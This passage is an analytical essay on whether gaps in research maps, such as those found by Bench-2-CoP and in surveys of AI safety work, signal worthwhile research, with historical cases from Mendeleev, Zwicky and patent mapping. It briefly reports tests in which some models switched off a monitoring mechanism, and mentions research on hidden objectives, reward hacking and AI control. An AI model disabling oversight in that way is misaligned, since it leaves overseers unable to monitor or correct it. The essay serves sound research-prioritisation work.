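Even a large corpus can contain the wrong kind of material. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 test questions by the dangers that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers of the most powerful models to assess. The Code lists 13 capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and nine propensities, such as making things up.

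Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AIs, and coordination failures between AIs. The first three are capabilities that could help a system escape human control.

Prandi and colleagues used a language model as the coder, after checking it against experts on 597 questions. It found about 76 percent of the capability labels the experts gave. They argue that the zeros would remain despite a fair amount of coding error, and they are probably right. All the questions came from six sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects such as law and chemistry, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. There is little reason to expect such questions to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

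The choice of those six sets explains much of the result. Prandi and colleagues first listed 23 tests that five big developers had reported using. They kept five and added a sixth that was not on the list. They excluded tests of coding and mathematics as having little direct relevance to safety, although a test like SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software, is closer to automated AI research than any multiple-choice exam. They also left out tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although their list shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Those tests would have been an obvious place to look for questions on biological weapons. Together, the six sets had only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

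Researchers usually test for loss of control by giving a model a task and watching what it does. Several such tests existed before *Bench-2-CoP* appeared in August 2025. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had published RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. Apollo Research had tested whether models would switch off a mechanism meant to monitor them, and some models did. Britain's AI Security Institute had released RepliBench, which covers the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Academic groups had studied whether AI agents could collude through hidden messages, and whether they could share a fishery without exhausting it. So all five categories already contained some work.

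Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo, but reply that this work is often confidential and not part of any standard public system of accountability, which they take to confirm the gap. But some of this work was already public in December 2024, when OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described tests by both organisations. The reply also supports a smaller claim than the one in their discussion, that "we lack any standardized method" to detect these capabilities. A lack of standard tests is a reason to agree on standards and run the existing tests more widely, not necessarily to invent new ones.

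Their main practical conclusion still stands, since a developer could not show that its model is safe with these question sets alone.

The full cells in their grid may be more misleading than the empty ones. They count 88 percent of the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, because they treat hallucination as a component of it and ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination. MMLU supplies 88,648 of those questions. But a model that gets a chemistry question wrong has not manipulated anyone, and as Prandi and colleagues point out, treating factual questions this way confuses not knowing an answer with making one up.

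## Does a confirmed absence mean the work is worth doing?

A confirmed absence is a research gap only if the work is also worth doing, which is the fifth premise. Some people think a newcomer can achieve the most on a problem nobody has touched, while others suspect that capable people have already looked at it and moved on. Both can be right, and simple arithmetic helps show which consideration matters more in a given field.

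### The case for going first

Effective altruists, who look for the ways of doing good that achieve most per hour or dollar, often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, defines the three so that they multiply together:

- Importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
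- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one more person or dollar brings.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done by one more person or dollar. One new researcher doubles the size of a one-person field but adds only 0.1 percent to a field of 1,000, so an almost empty field has a large advantage if the other two factors are equal.

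The framework assumes diminishing returns because people take the best opportunities first. For example, mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it so vigorously that a new donor can probably do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours adds that early work on a new problem is informative because the problem may be easier than anyone thought.

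Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that returns to work in a field with many different problems are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the total effort yields about the same gain. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take one year of work, ten that take ten years and ten that take 100. Solving each group takes 10, 100 and 1,000 years respectively. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each group brings the same benefit for ten times the work of the group before.

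This argument holds only if difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. It does not require researchers to choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field in which people work on 100 problems at once, knowing nothing about their difficulty, and each problem is 5 percent harder than the last. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra unit of effort should achieve one fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the model it achieved about a quarter as much, close to the predicted fifth. A companion essay, Cotton-Barratt (2015), reports in *Part 4* supporting data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research.

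### What the formula gives for an empty cell

If the total value of work on a problem is a ln(x), where x is the effort so far, the next unit of effort is worth about a/x. Here a is importance times tractability, and 1/x is neglectedness.

A small x does not make up for a small a. Suppose monitoring AI agents has an a of 1,000 and has already had 100 person-years of work, so the next person-year is worth 10. Suppose also that protecting whistleblowers who report a speech recogniser's trouble with children's accents has an a of 2 and has had one person-year of work. The next person-year there is worth only 2, even though the field is 100 times more neglected.

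The formula breaks down at x = 0. As x approaches zero, a/x grows without limit, so every empty cell, including the one about whistleblowers and accents, would be a better choice than any filled one. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail at the beginning of a field, which is the stage an empty cell is at.

A related model shows what may happen there instead. Cotton-Barratt considers a single problem that somebody will solve after a certain amount of work, without knowing how much. Say it could take anything from 10 to 1,000 person-years, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success after z person-years is then

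ln(z/10) ÷ ln(1,000/10)

The chance of solving the problem is zero up to 10 person-years of work and 50 percent at 100. Just past the tenth year, each further year adds about 2 percentage points, the highest rate in the range. A lone researcher who works in the empty cell for one year therefore achieves nothing directly, though the year may be worthwhile if it persuades others to follow.

The resources already going towards a problem are seldom zero. Unless somebody has searched comprehensively, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes towards any problem, because even obscure ones usually attract some group. A search of published papers misses private work and work with other aims that helps indirectly. For instance, few institutes study how to prevent ageing, but much of biomedical research indirectly helps with it.

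Grids also make it easy to overstate a gap's importance by mistake. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem can look more pressing than a broad one, and insists on using the same definition of the problem to assess importance and neglectedness. A reviewer breaks this rule by arguing that AI-assisted bioweapons could kill millions and then counting only the papers on unlearning for bioweapons, which combines the importance of a whole column with the neglect of one cell. Even perfect unlearning would remove only part of the danger, so a is smaller for the cell than for the column.

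### The case for suspicion

Under the same framework, neglect is a good sign only if other people have neglected the problem for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way, yet few institutes work on preventing ageing, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to prevent. These scientists' absence from the field is evidence about tractability, and treating it purely as an advantage ignores what they may know.

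Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Suppose a crowded field has 100 cells, 30 of them promising. Researchers have had time to find most of the good ideas, so a promising cell might have a 20 percent chance of still being empty and an unpromising one a 90 percent chance. That leaves 6 promising cells and 63 unpromising ones empty. The chance that an empty cell is promising is then 6 in 69, or about 9 percent, compared with 30 percent of all cells.

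In a young field, people have not had time to try everything. Suppose 30 of 100 cells are promising, and 70 percent of the promising cells and 95 percent of the unpromising ones are still empty. That leaves 21 promising empty cells and about 66 unpromising ones. An empty cell then has a 24 percent chance of being promising, only a little below the 30 percent chance for any cell.

These inputs are invented, but any reasonable inputs would give a result in the same direction. An empty cell is stronger evidence that the work isn't worth doing when the field is crowded, because more people have had the chance to fill it. A blank in the row for RLHF, which companies and universities have studied for years, is a worse sign than a blank in a row on how large groups of AI agents behave.

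An empty cell is also weaker evidence that the work is unpromising when the corpus is small. Suppose chance alone would put 0.3 papers in an unpromising cell, and a promising one attracts three times as many. The unpromising cell would be empty 74 percent of the time and the promising one 41 percent. If a cell had a 30 percent chance of being promising before the search, finding it empty lowers that chance only to 19 percent.

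Diminishing returns favor working in an empty cell, but the suspicion that the cell is unpromising favors a filled one. In the crowded field above, 24 of the 31 filled cells are promising, or 77 percent. Suppose a filled cell has had ten times as much effort as an empty one, counting unpublished work, and that unpromising cells are worth nothing. By the a/x rule, the next researcher achieves ten times as much in a promising empty cell as in a promising filled one. But the filled cell is about nine times as likely to be promising, so the two choices have nearly equal expected value.

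In the young field, the filled cell is only three times as likely to be promising, so the empty one is more than three times as good. If anything, this overstates the empty cell's advantage, since a/x may not hold when so little work has been done.

### Why nobody has done it

Finding out why a particular cell is empty is much more useful than relying on a general probability. The map-maker can often do this by asking a few people who work on related problems.

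People in the field may know of somebody who tried and gave up. Researchers rarely publish failures, so a cell looks just as empty after three abandoned projects as after none. In the example of a problem that could take 10 to 1,000 person-years, a newcomer who knew of no earlier attempts would expect a 2.2 percent chance of success per person-year just after the first ten. If others had already spent 100 person-years on it without success and published nothing, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives 0.4 percent for the next one. The problem may still be worth attempting, but the chance of solving it in the next person-year is about a fifth of what the newcomer expected.

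The work may have required a tool or a more capable model that didn't exist yet. For example, nobody could properly test how AI agents collude over a long project until agents could complete one. If the obstacle disappeared only recently, the long absence is weak evidence about the work's prospects, and this is probably the best kind of empty cell to find.

Some work is too dangerous to publish. A team that found a way around a chatbot's safeguards against bioweapons might tell only the developer, leaving the cell empty. A newcomer who filled it could repeat finished work and then publish the part the first team had good reason to withhold. In a milder case, one respondent to an expert survey worried that research on forecasting new AI capabilities would also help people build them.

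*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) was a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It lists four other reasons for missing research: too little money, funders who don't know about the gap, a shortage of trained people, and no access to the most advanced models. These need different remedies. A grant does not help much if nobody has the skills to use it, and scholarships do not help if companies won't let outsiders test the relevant model.

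The reason an area is neglected can also strengthen the case for working on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers may benefit from understating their models' capabilities to meet regulatory standards. Companies may therefore invest too little in ways of detecting hidden capabilities, even if the research would be useful to everyone else.

Management researchers have had a similar debate about how to choose a research question. In 2011, Jörgen Sandberg and Mats Alvesson criticised "gap-spotting", or justifying a study by pointing to something the literature has not covered. They argued that this tends to produce uninteresting theories because it leaves a field's assumptions in place. They preferred researchers to question assumptions that everyone in the field shares. A grid's axes are assumptions of this kind, and filling every cell would not show whether a row was a bad idea.

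But a lot of useful research is uninteresting in this sense. A regulator who wants to know whether a safeguard works for 13-year-olds needs someone to test it on conversations with 13-year-olds, even if the results don't change any theory. Gap-spotting also seems less objectionable when a study has a practical purpose, because that purpose can justify the work on its own.

### Asking experts which risks are worst

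If an empty cell alone cannot justify the work, the map-maker needs to measure the need for it independently of the grid, for example with expert surveys.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

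If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Here are the five with the highest average severity, beside the counts from Hung and colleagues' 684 US federal documents:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
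|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Power centralization stands out because the experts consider it about as severe as the other risks, but the documents hardly mention it. This mismatch is a much better reason to investigate than the low count alone, though competition law may already address part of the risk.

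The experts also rated a future in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, and they still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Three of the five (power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) each appear in fewer than 40 of the 684 documents.

These percentages are better for comparing risks than for predicting disasters. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey.

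The survey did not ask how tractable each risk is, and the difference between its two futures doesn't establish this either. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points with pragmatic measures, but a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues could not separate that effect from tractability. A high severity rating can therefore establish that a risk is important, but not that it is tractable.

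AI welfare has the most reliable zero of any topic in the federal documents, but it has no usable rating of need to compare with that zero. The severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system, and experts disagreed about what they were rating. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low scores as a judgment that the topic is unimportant.

### Finance, health care and the missing documents

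Hung and colleagues used the same survey to look for gaps by sector. The experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues rescaled these ratings to 0–1 and subtracted the sector's share of attention, the proportion of documents on a risk that also mention the sector.

For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which is 1.0 on the new scale. Only 20 percent of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the difference is 0.8. A sector's overall score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared differences.

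Finance had the largest score. It got the top vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but it appears in fewer than 30 percent of the documents on any of the seven broad groups of risk. When Hung and colleagues also accounted for how thoroughly the documents covered each sector, finance and health care scored highest.

The ranking is more useful than the scores because the two scales measure different things. A vulnerability of 1.0 does not mean that every document on a risk should mention the sector. Most documents are narrow, so nearly every sector appears to get too little attention, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. Squaring creates another problem, because too much attention raises a sector's score just as too little does. This probably matters little for finance, but it could affect public administration, which the documents mention often.

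Finance and health care are also among the most heavily regulated sectors, and the archive mostly excludes general laws, so Hung and colleagues present the mismatches as places to investigate. For finance and fraud, the next step would be to read the existing banking rules and see which AI scams they don't cover.

### Asking experts which research would help

For a map of research, the most relevant survey is the one by O'Brien and colleagues, because it asked about tractability as well as importance. They invited 515 researchers and got answers from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents chose from 105 areas of technical research and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

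- Solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
- An additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25. These are some of the results:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
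|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.3 |
| Controlling who can use a model, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |

The last two are nearly as important as the others, or more so, but $10 million would not achieve much in either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years. An empty cell in one of these areas could be well worth filling but still a bad choice for a graduate student.

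Raising a cell's score because the cell is empty risks counting neglect twice. The second statement is about what *additional* money would achieve, so a respondent should already have considered how much work exists.

The survey's ratings are also uncertain because some areas had very few raters. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and four rated its tractability. Twenty-nine of the 105 areas had too few ratings to rank. The published list of the 15 most promising areas also includes two with tractability below 4, although the stated rule was at least 4 for both importance and tractability.

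Empty cells are especially hard to assess this way. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and these people may favour their own subject. An area with no papers has nobody to invite. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the list of 105, but nobody rated those. To get a rating for an empty cell, a map-maker would have to describe the missing study to experts in neighbouring areas, preferably without telling them that the cell is empty.

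Multi-agent risk seems to be both rarely covered and in need of work. It appears in only nine of the 684 federal documents, and experts in the Delphi survey agreed that several sectors are highly vulnerable to it. In the IAPS survey, every area of research on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 30. The federal documents show a shortage of rules rather than of research, so a sensible project might be to work out what a regulator could require of a company whose AI agents deal with other companies' agents.

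## What has happened when empty cells were used as a guide?

People have looked for discoveries in the blanks of tables for more than 150 years, so there is a record of how well the practice works. Its most famous success is the periodic table, in which the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left spaces for undiscovered elements and described some of them years before they were found.

### Mendeleev's blanks

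In 1869, Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic mass and saw that similar properties recurred at intervals, so related elements lined up in columns. Where the next known element's properties did not match the next column, he left a space. Lente (2019), in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*, counts 29 of these spaces in an early version of the table, four of them with a predicted atomic mass.

In 1871, Mendeleev described three missing elements in detail by working from their neighbours. One belonged between aluminium and indium in its column and next to zinc in its row, so he expected an atomic mass of 68, a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre and a low melting point. Four years later a French chemist discovered gallium, which has an atomic mass of 69.7 and a density of 5.9, and melts at about 30 °C. Scandium followed in 1879 and germanium in 1886, and both matched his descriptions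 well.

Mendeleev also made many other predictions, mostly in passing, and these did less well. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri lists 16 predictions in all, and Lente lists 24:

| Predictions counted | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Described in detail in 1871 | 3 | 3 |
| Scerri's list | 8 | 16 |
| Lente's list | 10 | 24 |

Scerri concludes that a success rate of one half is "clearly not outstanding". Stewart (2018) replies in *Mendeleev's predictions* that the failures should not all count equally, because five of them came from one flaw in the layout. Mendeleev's table alternated rows of seven elements with rows of eleven, and he assumed that this pattern continued after barium. But the next elements are the lanthanides, a group of very similar metals that do not spread out across his columns. He left a whole row empty there, and the five elements he expected in it do not exist.

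Stewart's argument is reasonable, but the successes also came from one insight, so the same rule would reduce their number too. Readers of research grids can learn from how one bad assumption about the categories produced a series of false gaps, each of which looked like a separate missing element.

Mendeleev partly noticed the problem, writing in 1871 that the absence of a whole row "can hardly be an accident". A large empty block does need an explanation, and in this case the table had the wrong shape. He never corrected it, which Stewart (2019), in *The limits of Mendeleev's insight*, blames on an inflexible belief in the alternating rows. Mendeleev's last table, from 1904, had 71 elements, when chemists knew 84. A year later the Swiss chemist Alfred Werner cut out the empty region and put the lanthanides to one side, much as modern tables do.

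The table also had no column, and so no blanks, for the gases that hardly react with anything, which were one of the largest gaps in chemistry. When William Ramsay's laboratory found argon in the 1890s, Mendeleev first suspected that it was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. He added the column after Ramsay found several more such gases. A grid can only have blanks for combinations of categories its maker has already thought of.

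Chemists found the first three elements to fill Mendeleev's blanks while analysing minerals, not by following the blanks, and Mendeleev or somebody else noticed the match afterwards. Mendeleev first guessed the wrong blank for germanium, and two other chemists corrected him. Later chemists did search for missing elements on purpose. In 1925, a German team looking for the heavier relatives of manganese found rhenium. They also announced the other missing relative, element 43, but nobody could confirm it, and physicists first made that element artificially in 1937.

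Mendeleev could describe an element nobody had seen because his axes followed a regularity in nature. Ordering elements by atomic mass nearly orders them by number of protons, and the columns reflect how the outer electrons are arranged. He knew neither fact, but because of them, the elements around an empty cell indicated the properties of the missing one.

Most research grids don't follow a natural law as the periodic table does. Their rows and columns are lists of threats and methods, usually in arbitrary order. Even if unlearning removes a model's knowledge of virology and filters block requests from fraudsters, unlearning may do nothing about fraud. An element either exists or doesn't, whereas researchers can fill almost any cell in a research grid by writing a paper. So the successful prediction of gallium is good evidence that empty cells are a useful guide in tables that follow a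 natural law, but very weak evidence that they are useful in tables that sort papers by topic.

### Zwicky's engines

Fritz Zwicky's propulsion work is a closer comparison, because an engineer also chooses the categories and decides which empty cells are worth the money. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes the box of engine types that Zwicky published in 1962. Its six parameters have 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values, which gives 576 combinations.

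Zwicky (1948), in *Fritz Zwicky*, a lecture he gave at Oxford, credited the method with a series of remarkable jet engines. He added that the war had provided the means to build what the analysis suggested, and that this lucky circumstance "contributed largely to the successes". Without a comparison group of engineers who had the same money but didn't use the method, we can't tell how much the method contributed.

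Zwicky's best example was the hydrojet, an underwater engine whose fuel reacts with water instead of air. He wrote in *The March Into Inner and Outer Space* (1961) that his analysis led him to conceive of several such engines in 1943. In March 1949, Time reported that the US Navy was so excited about the engine that it would not let Zwicky talk about it.

But Baronowski (1944), in a thesis at Zwicky's university, mentioned several other people working on underwater jets and thought that a group at Westinghouse, an electrical company, was perhaps doing the most extensive work. That suggests engineers could find this blank without Zwicky's box.

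In 1943 Zwicky also proposed the terrajet, an engine for travelling through solid earth. Eighteen years later, he complained that nobody else seemed to have seriously considered such vehicles. Someone who believes in an empty cell will see that lack of interest as neglect. Nobody uses such vehicles today. The hydrojet and the terrajet had the same inventor and date from the same year, and a funder could not have told from their novelty alone which one to back.

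Forty years after Zwicky's book, a US National Research Council committee repeated the exercise for aircraft. An appendix to its report, *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003), combines ten energy cycles, two modes of operation, three ways of pressurising, five ways of releasing energy and eight propulsion mechanisms. Together these would give 2,400 combinations.

As it went, the committee removed combinations that broke the laws of physics, such as continuous engines in which the fluid would have to flow against the pressure. It set others aside because their energy sources were too weak for anything but niche aircraft. That left 204 options.

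The stated purpose was to suggest that aircraft propulsion has many unexplored ideas, but the committee concluded that only "a very few" of the 204 deserved more than passing attention. The only ones it named were modified versions of the Brayton cycle, which ordinary jet engines already use. A new material could change that judgment. Still, this is one of the few cases in which people built a large grid, properly filtered out the impossible cells and reported how many of the rest looked good.

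### Blank areas on patent maps

Companies look for inventions in a similar way, by mapping existing patents. In 2009, Sungjoo Lee, Byungun Yoon and Yongtae Park published a widely used method. A computer counts keywords in a set of patents, and a statistical technique reduces the counts to two dimensions, so that patents with similar wording appear close together on the map. Large areas with few patents are "vacancies".

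Before treating a vacancy as an opportunity, Lee, Yoon and Park checked whether the patents around it were technologically important and whether the keywords in that area were becoming more common. These checks resemble a test of the fifth premise, that the work is worth doing.

An empty area on such a map can also be hard to interpret. Each axis mixes many keywords, so a point in that area may not correspond to any invention that anyone could describe. In 2012, Changho Son and colleagues used a different kind of map that let them translate an empty point back into a list of keywords. An engineer can then ask what device would have those keywords, which is a version of the one-sentence test for research cells.

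Neither of these checks shows whether vacancies lead to good inventions. The natural test is to draw a map from old patents and see how many of its vacancies later patents fill. The test needs a comparison with blank areas chosen at random, because a growing industry will fill many areas whatever the map shows. If inventors filled 60 of 100 recommended vacancies within ten years, but also 58 of 100 random blank areas, the recommendations would have been little better than chance. Even a clear difference would show only that the method can predict where companies will file patents. It would not show that filling a vacancy is profitable, since many patents never earn any money.

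### Unusual combinations in science

Much larger studies have looked at whether unusual combinations lead to influential science. In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined which journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. They counted a pair of journals as unusual if it appeared less often than it did when they repeatedly shuffled the citations at random, much like the shuffling test for research grids.

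A paper counted as a hit if it was in the top 5 percent by citations. Papers whose references were mostly very conventional but included a few unusual pairs had the highest hit rate, about 9 percent. The rate was between 5 and 6 percent for papers with only one of these two features and about 2 percent for papers with neither.

So novelty helped mainly when a paper combined it with a lot of familiar material. For someone choosing a cell, this suggests that a project applying a well-understood method to one new threat is a better choice than one in which everything is new.

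In 2017, Jian Wang and colleagues studied something closer to empty cells, pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Papers that made the most distant new pairs were more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent. Their citation counts also varied more, and other researchers took longer to notice them, so a funder who judged them after two or three years could easily have dismissed them.

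In 2023, Feng Shi and James Evans studied tens of millions of papers and patents with a model that predicts which topics and journals researchers will combine next. In an earlier version of the work, they reported that, given a real combination from the following year and a random one, the model assigned the real one the higher probability 95 percent of the time. The combinations with the lowest predicted probability were the most likely to become highly cited. They typically came from researchers who took on a problem in a field far from their own.

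The 95 percent figure for prediction is as informative as the finding about citations, because nobody could predict the next combinations so well if researchers filled empty ones at random. Researchers avoid most combinations, and the surprising papers in the data are the rare cases in which somebody had a reason to try one of them.

All three studies give only weak support for picking an empty cell from a grid, because they compare published papers and leave out unusual projects that failed, that journals rejected or that nobody thought worth starting. A random empty cell may resemble those projects more than it resembles the successes.

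In 2015, Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans used millions of biomedical abstracts to trace which chemicals researchers had studied together. They separated papers that introduced a new chemical or a new link from papers that explored known ones. Innovative papers were rare and more likely to have a high impact, but Foster and colleagues estimated that the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of publishing nothing.

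An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose 100 conventional projects lead to 80 papers, and 5 percent of those papers are hits, which makes 4 hits. If 100 unusual projects lead to only 40 papers, and 9 percent of those are hits, that makes 3.6. Journal readers see only the published papers, so unusual work looks nearly twice as successful to them, although it produced slightly fewer hits per project.

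This calculation concerns a researcher's career, and a funder may reasonably weigh the risk differently. Foster and colleagues also studied prizewinners and concluded that the chance of an extraordinary result could explain why scientists take such risks. A foundation that can pay for 50 risky projects needs only a few to succeed. But citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, which is a poor guide to whether a safeguard protects people.

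### Eleven areas at three companies

AI safety has one early research map that included predictions. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined 11 research areas based on existing agendas and conversations with experts, and assigned each paper to the one area that fitted best.

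Fifty of the 80 papers were about improving human feedback (31) or interpreting what happens inside a model (19). Five areas had two papers or fewer:

| Area | Papers | What Delaney and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by design (systems that are safer than today's by construction) | 2 | Incentives stay weak |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms (models built to show a flaw, so that people can study it) | 1 | Incentives stay weak |
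| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Incentives stay weak |
| Control (keeping a model safe to use even if it is misaligned) | 0 | Growth if outsiders show promise |

This is a list of categories rather than a full grid, so a zero resembles an empty row. Chance does not explain the zeros well. If all 11 areas had been equally popular, 80 papers would have left any of them empty less than 1 percent of the time.

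The way papers were collected and sorted better explains at least one of the empty cells. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had helped create Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. That work was missing because some titles lacked the search terms, some first authors worked elsewhere, and the company's website did not link to some of the papers. Work on debate between AI systems was classified under human feedback. Delaney and colleagues say that the zero understates what the companies were doing.

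An earlier version also missed relevant papers because of an error in their code, which they corrected in September 2024. The correction may be incomplete, because one passage still refers to 17 papers on interpretability instead of 19.

The zero for control has a simpler cause. The paper that introduced the approach under that name appeared in December 2023, so the label existed for only the last eight of the 31 months. New rows are often empty because researchers haven't had time to fill them.

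Delaney and colleagues based their predictions on whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They left out how promising the research was, whether it might do harm, and who would be best placed to do it, and warned that the map alone could not identify good funding opportunities. But they suggested that the three areas with weak incentives might progress slowly without outside support.

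For model organisms, they expected little commercial benefit and some risk of bad publicity from building misaligned models on purpose. They added that Anthropic, which had pioneered the approach, might continue anyway. It did, and it was not alone. At least four papers that fit the category followed:

- Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which three of four teams worked out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model
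- OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025)
- Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025)
- *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 flawed models from researchers working with Anthropic

So the general expectation was wrong, although the exception for Anthropic was right. The companies had more use for these models than the analysis suggested, because testing an auditing method requires a model with a known flaw. Outsiders also helped create the demand. Academics and a small non-profit, Truthful AI, first reported emergent misalignment in early 2025, and OpenAI's paper built on their result. By the end of that year, Arb Research's review listed 17 papers on the subject.

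The result for multi-agent safety is mixed. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that the topic would become more relevant as companies built AI agents, but that it would remain hard to say who was at fault for an accident. Google DeepMind published *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety* in 2025, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* in 2026. All three examine what can happen when many AI agents trade, cooperate or hand work to one another. But the company's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, concentrated on misuse and misalignment and set aside risks from interactions among many parties. In its review, Arb Research estimated that only about 10 to 15 people worked on tools for aligning multiple AIs, and about 10 on the theory.

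As expected, the best-known safety-by-design projects are outside the three companies. ARIA, a British government research agency, backed one with £59 million, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit in 2025 to develop another, Scientist AI. Google researchers published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that year, on how to stop instructions hidden in a document from hijacking an AI agent. But that paper puts protections around an ordinary language model, whereas Delaney and colleagues used "safety by design" to mean alternatives to the way such models are built.

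Control also went as expected. Outsiders at Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed the idea, and the companies then took it up. Arb Research's review lists 22 papers on control, with people at all three companies among the contributors.

Because these are examples and not a new count using the original search, they can show that an area is no longer empty but not what share of the companies' work it receives. They still show how little one could predict from the original counts. Control and multi-agent safety both started at zero, and model organisms had fewer papers than safety by design. Delaney and colleagues made their correct predictions by considering why each area was empty and who might want to fill it.

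### The neglected areas of 2022

Dan Hendrycks and a co-author had published a different kind of list on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. It covered problems that researchers could study with experiments without making AI systems much more capable in general. They gave each problem one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and listed criticisms of it. They called two areas extremely neglected: power-averseness (training models not to gain more power than they need) and moral decision-making.

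The list was better than a grid with blanks because people who knew the field judged which problems nobody was working on, and they rated the value of the work separately. But the dot ratings did little to separate the options. All four problems under the heading of alignment got the top rating for importance and for neglectedness. Three of them got two dots for tractability, and automated moral philosophy, which the post said nobody was working on, got one.

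Hendrycks also had a stake in the answer, since according to the post he and his co-authors were already developing ways to penalise and limit a model's power. That doesn't make the claim of neglect wrong, because people often notice a gap when they have started to work in it, but readers should know when someone who points out a gap also hopes to fill it.

In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from 134 text-based adventure games. It measures how much power an AI player seeks and how often the player behaves unethically, so it contributed to both neglected areas. The companies did less; Delaney and colleagues found just three papers from them on power-seeking in two and a half years.

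Power-averseness was still a small research area in 2025. Arb Research's review that year has no agenda with that name. The closest is a theoretical agenda on predicting how powerful systems will behave, with ten papers and at most ten people. Honest AI had the same ratings as power-averseness in 2022, but the post predicted that it would soon be less neglected because machine-learning researchers would easily accept the idea. In the 2025 review, lie detection had 11 papers and between 10 and 50 people, and finding out what a model really knows had nine papers and between 20 and 40 people.

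Research on moral decision-making grew, but largely under other names. The 2022 post described models that would represent several ethical theories and weigh them against one another, like parties in a parliament. Anthropic and OpenAI instead wrote long documents describing how their models should behave, and trained the models to follow them. The 2025 review lists 11 papers on such documents and another 14 on the values that models already have. Someone who looked for "moral decision-making" in 2025, using the 2022 labels, could have found an empty row even though research on the subject was active.

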